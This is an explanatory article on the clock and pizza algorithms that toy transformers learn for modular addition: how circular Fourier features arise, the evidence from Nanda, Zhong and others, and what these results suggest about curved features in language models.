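# Clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition, and what they foretold about curved features in language models

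## What is modular addition, and what makes a feature curved?

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. To add two numbers, we divide their sum by a whole number p, called the modulus, and keep the remainder. Hours on a clock add this way with p = 12, so six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, or 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). The only numbers used are 0 to p − 1, and adding 1 to p − 1 gives 0.

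Modular addition has been a favourite test case since 2022 in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out what calculation it performs. An experimenter can write down every possible question (a modulus of 113 gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 of them), train a network on some, test it on the rest, and know exactly what a correct procedure has to achieve. Toy networks, meaning small ones trained from scratch on this one task, place the numbers on circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported that large language models also have circles, for weekdays and months. Whether the toy circles foretold these depends a good deal on what we mean by a circle in a network and what we claim about it.

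### The parts of a one-layer transformer

Most of the toy networks are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but with only one layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual vocabulary for their parts. For example, a network might receive three symbols, "8", "6" and "=", and have to give its answer at the "=".

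An embedding table turns each symbol into a vector, a list of, say, 128 numbers. These numbers start out random and training adjusts them, so at first nothing in the table encodes that 8 comes after 7. Each vector is the starting value of a residual stream, the running vector at that position to which later parts of the network add their output.

At first the stream at "=" contains no information about 8 or 6, so attention has to bring it over. Each attention head computes a weight for each position, mixes the vectors there in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the stream at "=". The MLP then processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, called the neuron's pre-activation, and applies a nonlinear function to it. In these networks the function is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The MLP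 then adds weighted sums of the neurons' outputs to the stream.

Finally, an unembedding table converts the stream at "=" into p scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

Almost all of this is weighted sums. In the simplest versions, only attention and the neurons' nonlinear function can do anything harder, such as multiplying two numbers or taking an absolute value.

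### One direction, or a circle

A list of 128 numbers is also a point in a 128-dimensional space, called activation space. A feature is, loosely, some property of the input that the network represents there. Researchers commonly assume that each feature has its own direction, and that the further the point lies along that direction, the more of the property is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea's current popularity to a 2022 formulation and lists many cases that fit it. In Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and pushing activations along it steered the model's text towards the bridge. The survey also separates a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak version, on which some are. One good counterexample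 would refute the strong version, but it's much harder to say what would refute the weak one.

Suppose the hours are stored in order along a line, with 0 (twelve o'clock) at the left end and 11 at the right. Ten and eleven o'clock are neighbours, as they should be, but eleven and twelve are as far apart as the line allows. Adding an hour means moving one step to the right from every hour except eleven, which requires moving all the way back to the left end.

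The same problem affects the logits. Suppose the network adds two such positions and gets a sum between 0 and 22. The answer 2 is correct when the sum is 2 or 14. If each logit is a multiple of the sum plus a constant, its graph is a straight line, and one straight line can lie above the others only on a single unbroken interval. So if 2 has the highest logit at sums of 2 and 14, it also has the highest logit at every sum from 3 to 13, where it is wrong. A further nonlinear step that folds the line over could avoid this, so a line can still encode hours, though awkwardly.

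A circle removes the awkwardness, because 2 and 14 are the same point on it. The general recipe sends a number x to

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k x}{p},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k x}{p}\right)$$

where k is a whole number, the frequency. It fixes how far the point turns when x rises by one, namely k/p of a full circle. An ordinary clock has p = 12 and k = 1, so each hour is a turn of 30 degrees. With k = 5 each hour is a turn of 150 degrees, and the hours come in a different order as one goes round:

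- k = 1: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11
- k = 5: 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7

The k = 5 circle looks scrambled (musicians may recognise the circle of fourths), but it works just as well for arithmetic. Adding an hour is the same turn wherever one starts, including from twelve to one. k = 2 works less well because six o'clock and twelve o'clock fall on the same point, leaving only six points for the twelve hours. This can't happen when p is prime, which is one convenience of the moduli in the toy experiments (53, 59, 97 and 113). Frequencies k and p − k give the same circle in opposite directions, so there are only 56 different circles for p = 113. A trained network often has several of them at once.

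Work on language models more often uses the period, T = p/k, which is how much x must increase for the point to return to where it started. A circle with T = 10 represents only the last digit of a number. A Fourier feature is a sine and cosine with the same period, represented along two directions in activation space.

A curved feature is a quantity that a network represents by position along a curve in a few dimensions, rather than by distance along one direction. The curve can be open or closed, and the simplest closed example is a circle. Many papers instead use the term feature manifold, which *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) defines as a low-dimensional surface within activation space that corresponds to one concept.

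"Curved" is easy to confuse with "nonlinear". In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah concedes that the company's earlier definition of linearity combined two ideas. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, so that two features present together add up and a stronger feature is a longer vector. A circle contradicts the first idea but not necessarily the second, since it lies in a flat plane and a network can read the sine and the cosine each with an ordinary weighted sum. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly argues that no single direction is enough for days and months, but that a two-dimensional feature is compatible with linearity. However, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out that a direction which carries the value of a sine may not be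 linear in Olah's sense. Doubling the sine of an hour does not represent the same hour more strongly, and the result may not be the sine of any angle.

Engels and colleagues offer a criterion for deciding whether something like a circle is a single feature or two one-dimensional ones. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. A map position may well split this way, since latitude and longitude can be roughly independent. No rotation makes the coordinates of a point on a circle independent, because a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0.

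The criterion doesn't test whether the points between the labelled ones mean anything. Olah suggests that if a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuous feature. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) looked for such in-between meanings on the weekday circle and found that it behaves more like seven separate states arranged in a ring.

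### How the circles first came to light

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the answer table for operations such as addition and division modulo 97, then tested them on the rest. Some networks memorised the training entries but did no better than chance on the others for a very long time, then climbed to near-perfect accuracy. They called this delayed generalisation grokking. In one run on division, a network trained on half the table reached close to perfect accuracy on that half within 1,000 steps, but needed nearly a million to do the same on the other half.

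Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and saw a ring traced out by steps of 8 rather than 1. For p = 97, a circle of frequency 12 would look like this, since 12 × 8 = 96, one short of 97. They remarked that embeddings for modular arithmetic tend towards circles or cylinders, but did not take the observation further.

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) tracked the embeddings through training using principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in which a cloud of points spreads most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two directions gives the flat picture that preserves the most spread. With p = 53 and embeddings of 256 dimensions, the points had no clear shape while the network was only memorising, and formed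 a circle just as accuracy on unseen sums reached 100 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also explained why a tidy layout helps with plain addition, without wrapping. Their simplest network adds the two embeddings and passes on only the total. Suppose it has learned from training that 6 + 8 = 14, and suppose the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same total as those of 6 and 8. Then the network gets 5 + 9 right without having trained on it, because everything after the addition receives the same input. They note that the circle in the transformer is weaker evidence, because no method of flattening is guaranteed to reveal whatever structure exists. A shapeless picture early in training therefore does not prove that the embeddings had no structure then.

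### Four claims about a curve

People tend to conclude too much from a picture of a circle. They might be making at least four different claims: that the network represents some information, that it uses that information, that a component does a particular job, or that the shape arose in a particular way. Evidence for one is often no evidence for another. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the first three in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

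A presence claim is a claim that the shape exists. A clear example is the claim that Liu and colleagues' 53 points form a ring. A plot or a simple read-out is enough to support such a claim.

A use claim is a claim that the network's output depends on the shape. Supporting it requires changing the activations and seeing what happens to the answer. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) deleted the few frequencies that their network appeared to rely on, and performance fell to chance. Deleting the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved it. Information can be present in a network's activations without affecting its output. In the vision models of *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a count of objects is easy to read from certain final-layer activations, but swapping those activations for others no longer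 affects the prediction. *The Objective Decides* (2026) describes a network that predicts the motion of a physical system. The system's energy can be read almost perfectly from the network's activations, but changing the stored energy altered the next prediction no more than a change in a random direction did.

An algorithm claim is about which procedure the network runs on the shape. Interventions that show the network uses the shape don't settle this, because quite different procedures can depend on the same circle. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of a toy network, found circular embeddings in both, and concluded that one computes the answer by multiplying, while the other averages the two input points and computes the answer from their midpoint. To support such a claim, researchers have to derive something the rival procedure would not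 produce, such as a particular pattern in the logits, and then check for it.

An origin claim explains why the shape formed. For language models, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) draws on earlier results that trace curved shapes to symmetries in the statistics of the training data. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports that a ring of months can appear when a network squeezes correlated one-dimensional features into too little space. Neither explanation requires the model to do modular addition. A toy network trains on abstract symbols and a table of sums, so it has no text from which to learn such statistics.

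Toy circles might be a "precedent" in two senses. They might have been an inspiration, meaning that people looked for circles in language models because they had seen them in small ones. The evidence for that is what researchers read, cited and said they were trying to do. Engels and colleagues, for example, cite the toy circles and present their own work as joining that line of research to the study of large models. Or the toy results might have provided a successful prediction, which requires an expectation that followed from the toy case, could have turned out wrong, and was then checked. A prediction also earns more credit the more surprising it is. Anybody who knows that weeks repeat might have guessed at a circle of weekdays without training a toy network, so finding one earns the toy results only modest credit. A much riskier guess is that a language model adds six months to August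 with the same kind of modular arithmetic as the toy networks, and it failed when Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested it on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*.

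## How does the clock algorithm add by rotating points on a circle?

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small trained transformer and described each step it uses to add two numbers. They called the procedure Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues renamed it the clock algorithm later in 2023. Nanda and Lieberum had already described it in a 2022 blog post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*.

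The clock algorithm turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and finds the answer that matches the total. The network has only the sines and cosines of the angles, though, and adding two cosines does not give the cosine of the summed angle.

### The four steps

Write w = 2πk/p for the angle that one unit is worth on a circle of frequency k. To add a and b:

1. The embedding table supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number, and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second.
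2. Attention and the MLP multiply these together in pairs and combine the products, which gives the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights turn the result back by the angle of c and take the cosine of whatever angle is left:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

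4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores. The total for c is its logit.

(In their summary of the algorithm Nanda and colleagues misprint the first identity, with cos(wa) where cos(wb) belongs.)

The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when the leftover angle is a whole number of turns. For a prime p, this happens only when c is the remainder of a + b divided by p. Only step 2 multiplies two quantities that both change with the input. Step 3 multiplies by cos(wc) and sin(wc), which are constants for each answer c, so the network can store them as weights.

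Take 8 + 6 on an ordinary clock (p = 12, k = 1), where 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. As points on the circle, 8 is (−0.5, −0.866) and 6 is (−1, 0). The identities give

- cosine: (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5
- sine: (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866

The point (0.5, 0.866) is at 60 degrees, or two o'clock. In step 3, the answer 2 scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866, 5 and 11 score 0, and 8, directly opposite 2, scores −1.

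Two of the four products in that example are zero because the sine of 180 degrees is zero. With 8 + 5, all four are nonzero. Five o'clock is at 150 degrees, or (−0.866, 0.5), so the cosine of the summed angle is 0.433 + 0.433 = 0.866 and its sine is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which puts the result at 30 degrees, or one o'clock.

Simply adding the two points would not have worked. For 8 and 6 the total is (−1.5, −0.866), which points to 210 degrees, or seven o'clock, halfway between the two inputs. (The pizza algorithm nevertheless starts from this halfway point.)

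### Why one circle is not enough

On a twelve-hour clock, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.866. With p = 113 and k = 1, one unit is worth about 3.2 degrees, and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The right answer still scores highest, so in exact arithmetic a single circle would be enough. But training rewards a network for giving the right answer a high probability, and a gap of g between two logits makes one answer e^g times as probable as the other. To make the right answer even ten times as probable as its neighbour, the network would have to multiply every score by about 1,500, which takes large weights that the training penalises.

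Choosing a different single frequency only changes which wrong answers score close to the correct one. At k = 14, an answer off by 1 scores only 0.71, but an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, one less than 113. Because p is prime, every frequency has two wrong answers that score this high.

These wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, though, which is why adding the scores helps. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table gives an answer's score on each circle by its distance from the correct answer, and the total if all five circles count equally.

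| Off by | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

An answer that is off by 8 gets nearly the same score as the right one from frequency 14, but almost the lowest possible score from frequency 35. An answer that is off by 16 scores highly on both of those circles but poorly on frequency 52. The answers 16 away in either direction still have the highest total of any wrong answers, 2.59 compared with 5 for the right answer. Even without scaling up the scores, that gap of 2.41 makes the right answer about eleven times as probable as its nearest rival. In the actual network, the strongest of the five circles has roughly one and a half times the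 weight of the weakest, but the principle is the same.

The key frequencies vary between training runs. Nanda and colleagues trained the same network four more times from different random starting weights and found three or four key frequencies each time, instead of these five. In one run, they were 2, 9, 19 and 31.

### Where the multiplication comes from

The main network has one layer, a residual stream 128 numbers wide, four attention heads and 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training sums). They used weight decay with a strength of 1, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update so that only useful weights stay large. The network grokked, reaching near-perfect accuracy on the other sums after about 10,000 epochs.

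Attention computes some of the products used in step 2. At the "=" position, each head divides nearly all its attention between the two numbers, so if the first gets weight A, the second gets about 1 − A. Nanda and colleagues found that A is very close to 1/2 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb)), where α and β are constants and each head has a single frequency w.

To see how this leads to a product, suppose that only the cosine part is present, with multiplier α, and that the head copies the sine of each number to the "=" position. Its output is then

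$$A\sin(wa) + (1-A)\sin(wb) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sin(wa)+\sin(wb)\big) + \alpha\big(\cos(wa)-\cos(wb)\big)\big(\sin(wa)-\sin(wb)\big)$$

Multiplying out the last two brackets gives terms that involve only a or only b, plus −sin(wa)cos(wb) − cos(wa)sin(wb), which equals −sin(w(a+b)). A head can multiply because its attention weights and the values they weight both depend on the input.

However, only two of the four heads do this, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two copy almost the same content as each other, but their attention weights vary in opposite directions, so the multiplied parts cancel and leave a plain sum of the two numbers' vectors. Nanda and colleagues think these heads serve to enlarge the circles, since weight decay keeps the embeddings small. Frequencies 14, 41 and 42 therefore get little multiplication before the MLP, and its neurons must do most of it.

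ReLU neurons can multiply, approximately, because a nonlinear function of a sum contains products. The ReLU of a number u equals half of u plus half of its absolute value, and over a limited range the absolute value roughly follows a parabola, so it behaves like a square. If u is cos(wa) + cos(wb), its square contains the product 2cos(wa)cos(wb). Zhong and colleagues emphasize attention more, calling its ability to multiply crucial to the clock algorithm. Where the multiplication happens has since become part of a larger dispute.

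A single neuron gives a rather messy result. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the output of one neuron at frequency 42 comes to approximately

$$109 - 39(\cos wa + \cos wb) - 76(\sin wa + \sin wb) + 36\sin(w(a+b)) - 10\cos wa\cos wb + 38\sin wa\sin wb$$

The last two terms would combine into a single cosine of the sum if their coefficients were equal and opposite. They aren't, so the terms combine into −24cos(w(a+b)) + 14cos(w(a−b)). The second of these depends on the difference between the two numbers, so it doesn't help find their sum, and neither do the terms in a or b alone. The output weights therefore have to combine many neurons so that the unwanted terms cancel. According to the blog post, they very nearly cancel in the trained network, leaving little at the logits except the products in the proportions that the identities require.

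### Four lines of evidence

Much of the evidence comes from the discrete Fourier transform. Each of the 128 embedding coordinates has a value for every number from 0 to 112. The transform expresses those values as the sum of a constant and 56 waves, each with a different frequency, and calculates the size of each wave. For random values, waves of every frequency would contribute. Nanda and colleagues found that only six frequencies contribute noticeably to the trained embeddings, and later parts of the network use five of them. The attention weights and the neurons' outputs are periodic too. The logits, as functions of both inputs, have only 20 large components out of more than 12,000, namely the four products of sines and cosines at each of the five frequencies. This regularity is unlikely to be an accident, but it shows only that the periodic structure is present.

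The weights between the neurons and the logits provide more specific evidence. Attention also feeds the logits directly, bypassing the MLP, but removing that path leaves accuracy unchanged, so a single 113 × 512 table of weights accounts for nearly everything after the neurons. The table could combine the neurons in up to 113 independent ways, but its rank is approximately 10, meaning that about ten combinations are enough. Ignoring the rest gives an error of under 0.55 per cent of the table's size. The ten combinations are a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, as step 3 requires.

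Nanda and colleagues then calculated what each of the ten combinations reads from the neurons, which should be cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) according to the algorithm. For the cosine at frequency 14 they got 44.6cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6sin(wa)sin(wb). The two multipliers are nearly equal, and the identity requires them to be equal. A single cosine or sine of the summed angle explains between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in each combination. This test checks the output of step 2 directly, and it could easily have failed. They also checked the logits, and found that a sum of five cosines with five adjustable multipliers explains 95 per cent of the variance across all 113 × 113 × 113 of them, about 1.4 million numbers.

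Individual neurons provide the third line of evidence. For 433 of the 512, a formula like the one above, using sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency, explains over 85 per cent of the variance. The neurons fall into groups by frequency, and each group affects the logits only through waves of its own frequency. The 44 neurons for frequency 14, for example, contribute almost only a sine and cosine of that frequency. So the network runs the same calculation five times in parallel, once for each frequency, mostly in separate sets of neurons.

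Finally, Nanda and colleagues replaced or deleted parts of the calculation and measured the loss on sums the network had not trained on. The loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the network gives to the right answer. A perfect network would have a loss of 0, and one that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
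| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) in the neurons' outputs | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the five key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten combinations, keep everything else | 5.27 |

Three of these changes lower the loss, even though the procedure removes most of the signal. The gains are tiny because the network already gave the right answer a probability of about 0.9999998, but they suggest that the researchers deleted noise rather than a second method the network also relied on. The bottom row is the strongest evidence, since without those ten combinations the network does worse than if it had rated every answer equally.

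Together, these results are very strong evidence that the network uses its circles and that the neurons' outputs contain the sine and cosine of the summed angle. They are weaker evidence about how the network computes the products. The pizza algorithm also scores answers by cos(w(a+b−c)), but with an extra factor that depends on the two inputs, so a good but imperfect fit to the clock formula doesn't rule out every other algorithm.

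### How widely the result holds

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis with two-layer transformers, moduli of 53 and 109, and other amounts of training data. They concluded that every network that was trained with weight decay and answered new sums correctly used some version of the algorithm. The cosines explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits when 70 per cent of the sums were used for training, but 64 per cent in a network that was trained on 80 per cent and used only two frequencies. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, didn't have sparse embeddings, though the cosines still explained between 71 and 89 per cent of the variance in their logits.

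Not all architectures learn only a handful of frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks with a single MLP layer and no attention learned every available frequency, which would be 56 for p = 113.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applied the read-off test to a different architecture, a diffusion model, which is a type of network that generates images. The model was trained to add numbers shown as pictures. In the simplest setting, where each number always has the same picture, its activations matched the same angle-sum identities.

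Networks trained on modular multiplication at first seemed to use all frequencies at once, unlike those trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to looking at the numbers in the wrong order. When p is prime, some number g has powers that run through all the remainders from 1 to p − 1, so we can label each remainder by its exponent. Multiplying two remainders then means adding their exponents, just as 2³ × 2⁴ = 2⁷. Once the numbers are in order of exponent, the embeddings become sparse and the neurons group by frequency, as they do for addition. A Fourier transform in the usual order can therefore miss a circle, and a search that finds no circles in some other network may have missed them for the same reason.

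### What happens during training

Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, so they could look for them earlier in training. They distinguish three phases. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorises the training sums, and deleting the five frequencies from its logits does no particular harm. From then until about epoch 9,400, deleting them increasingly harms performance on the training sums, so the network is coming to rely on the clock algorithm, though its loss on new sums stays high. Performance on new sums jumps only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the network has already learned the general method and weight decay removes what is left of the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to the clock algorithm needing smaller weights than memorisation for the same result, and their networks never made the switch without weight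 decay or another form of regularisation.

### What Nanda and colleagues claimed about larger models

They claimed to have fully reverse engineered the algorithm in their small networks, and offered this as a proof of concept for studying abilities that emerge suddenly in training. They did not claim that language models add this way. They noted that larger models solve much harder tasks with larger and more numerous circuits, that their own analysis took a lot of manual work, and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on this one task. They were unsure whether such methods would ever explain large models as fully, but found it relatively plausible that researchers would recover fragments of a large model's behaviour and make sense of them by analogy with small models.

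In a later review of the work, posted under his blog post with Lieberum, Nanda said he thought people overrated the algorithm and underestimated how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer language model. He wrote that the specific techniques were "not very useful on real models", but he still hoped they would prove relevant to how language models do addition.

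## How does the pizza algorithm add without multiplying?

The clock algorithm multiplies sines by cosines, and attention can do part of that multiplying. Zhong and colleagues took this ability away. They compared two one-layer transformers. In Model A, every attention head gives both numbers the same fixed weight, so attention can only add their vectors together. Model B has ordinary attention but is otherwise the same. Both learned to add modulo 59 without errors, and both put the numbers on circles. Model B behaves roughly as the clock algorithm predicts. Model A doesn't, and Zhong and colleagues worked out a different procedure for it, which they called the pizza algorithm. (One sentence in their paper has the two models the wrong way round.)

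The clock algorithm stays on the rim of the circle. The pizza algorithm averages the two input points, which usually gives a point inside the circle, and then finds which slice of the disc contains that point.

### Every answer has its own line

It is no coincidence that the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies towards seven o'clock, since seven is half of 14. Two standard identities give the midpoint of any two input points:

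$$\frac{\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}$$

$$\frac{\sin(wa)+\sin(wb)}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}$$

The last factor in each line is a coordinate of the point on the rim at half the summed angle. The factor before it is the same in both lines and depends only on the difference between the numbers. Its size is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When it is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre from that rim point.

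The table lists all the sums on a twelve-hour clock that give 2, ignoring the order of the two numbers.

| Sum | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | one o'clock | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | one o'clock | 0.866 |
| 11 + 3 | one o'clock | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | none | 0 |
| 9 + 5 | seven o'clock | 0.5 |
| 8 + 6 | seven o'clock | 0.866 |
| 7 + 7 | seven o'clock | 1 |

All seven midpoints lie on one line through the centre, from one o'clock to seven o'clock. The midpoints for pairs that add to 3 lie on another line, 15 degrees further round, and so on for all twelve answers. If we cut the disc halfway between neighbouring lines, we get 24 slices, two opposite ones for each answer. So a network can add by finding which pair of slices contains the midpoint, except when the midpoint is at the centre.

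### Doubling the angle with absolute values

The network now has half the summed angle. It has to recover the full angle and treat one o'clock and seven o'clock alike. Doubling the angle does both. One o'clock is at 30 degrees, which doubles to 60, and seven o'clock is at 210 degrees, which doubles to 420, the same position on the clock as 60, so both give the correct answer of two o'clock.

The usual formula for doubling an angle, cos 2t = cos²t − sin²t, needs squares, which are a kind of multiplication. Zhong and colleagues point out that absolute values do nearly as well:

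$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

The two sides agree at every multiple of 45 degrees and never differ by more than 0.17. A network also needs only two neurons to compute an absolute value, because |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u).

Call the midpoint (x, y), with t for half the summed angle and m for the factor cos(w(a−b)/2). Then x = m cos t and y = m sin t, so

$$|x| - |y| = |m|\,\big(|\cos t| - |\sin t|\big) \approx |m|\cos(w(a+b))$$

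The sine comes from the same trick with the axes turned by 45 degrees:

$$\frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt{2}} \approx |m|\sin(w(a+b))$$

From here on the procedure matches the clock's. On one circle, the two algorithms therefore score an answer as follows:

| Algorithm | Score for answer c |
|---|---|
| Clock | cos(w(a+b−c)) |
| Pizza | \|cos(w(a−b)/2)\| · cos(w(a+b−c)) |

For 8 + 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.433), at a distance of 0.866 from the centre. The first readout is 0.75 − 0.433 = 0.317 and the second is (1.183 − 0.317)/1.414 = 0.612. The point (0.317, 0.612) is at about 63 degrees, closest to two o'clock, which is at 60 degrees. The answer 2 scores highest at 0.69, followed by 3 at 0.61 and 1 at 0.58.

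An error of 3 degrees is harmless when the answers are 30 degrees apart. With p = 59 they are only 6.1 degrees apart, and this readout can be off by up to 3.2 degrees, just enough to pick a neighbouring answer. This readout is a simplified version, and the trained networks use many more neurons.

The extra factor in the pizza score doesn't depend on which version a network uses. If attention only adds, each neuron receives a weighted sum of x and y, which both contain the factor m. Apart from any constant offset, the neuron's pre-activation is m times something that depends only on a + b, and its output after a ReLU still scales with the size of m. This is why Zhong and colleagues identify the pizza algorithm by this factor rather than by any particular circuit.

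### How the neurons of a trained network do it

Zhong and colleagues analysed a network without attention that adds the two embeddings and passes the sum through two ReLU layers. Removing the second ReLU left accuracy at 100 per cent and slightly lowered the loss, so the network didn't need it. In the first layer, 44 neurons handle the largest circle. When the midpoint is at angle t, the weighted sum of those neurons for one output direction is close to 8cos(2t + 2), a wave at twice the angle, as the algorithm requires. This is a check on the neurons' combined output, but their 44 sets of weights look irregular, and it isn't obvious from them why the sum is so close to a simple wave.

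Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found the pattern in a similar network with constant attention. Each neuron responds most strongly when the midpoint lies in one particular direction, at angle φ, and its output weights most favour the answer at angle 2φ. So a neuron tuned to 30 degrees pushes up the answer at 60 degrees, and so does a neuron tuned to 210. If the neurons' directions are spread evenly round the circle, adding up their effects approximates an integral:

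$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(t-\varphi)\big)\cos(wc-2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

With a finite number of neurons, the network in effect approximates an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles under a curve. The formula with four absolute values is the same scheme with eight neurons, one every 45 degrees. On the four circles of the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum came within 3 to 5 per cent of the exact integral. They also trained 150 more networks, and the account fits most of the 151, but not all. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency, and the error was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the circles in those 100.

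### When two numbers are opposite

Seven o'clock is opposite one o'clock, and eight is opposite two. The midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 therefore both fall on the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. After averaging, the later parts of the network receive the same input from that circle for both sums, so they cannot tell the two sums apart from that circle alone.

With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come very close. For the worst pairs at p = 59, the pizza factor multiplies every score on that circle by 0.027, so a little noise can change which answer scores highest.

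Using several circles helps the pizza algorithm for the same reason it helps the clock, and also because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The three main circles in Model A have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The table gives the factor on each circle for four differences between the inputs, and the total if the circles are weighted equally.

| Difference | k = 17 | k = 3 | k = 44 | Total |
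|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.09 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

Numbers that differ by 10 are nearly opposite on the second circle, for example, but close together on the first.

Model A's embeddings also contained three more circles, each with twice the frequency of a main one. Zhong and colleagues call these accompanying pizzas. Doubling the frequency brings opposite numbers together. On the twelve-hour clock with k = 2, each hour is a turn of 60 degrees, so 1 and 7 both land at 60 degrees, and so does their midpoint. If the output weights flip the sign, this becomes 240 degrees, or eight o'clock on the main circle, which is right. For 2 + 8 the shared point is at 120 degrees, and the flip gives 300, or ten o'clock, also right. With w still standing for the main circle's angle, the accompanying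 circle's score for c is

$$-\cos(w(a-b))\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This score works only for numbers that are far apart on the main circle. For 1 + 1 it also favours eight o'clock, although the correct answer is 2. The three accompanying circles in Model A get 16.7 per cent of sums right on their own.

The finished Model A makes no errors with all six circles, and removing the three accompanying ones lowers its accuracy only to 99.7 per cent. These circles mattered more early in training. After 600 epochs of a run with constant attention, removing one of them lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the accompanying circles form to cover the weak spots of the main ones, and that weight decay later removes most of their influence but leaves them visible in the embeddings.

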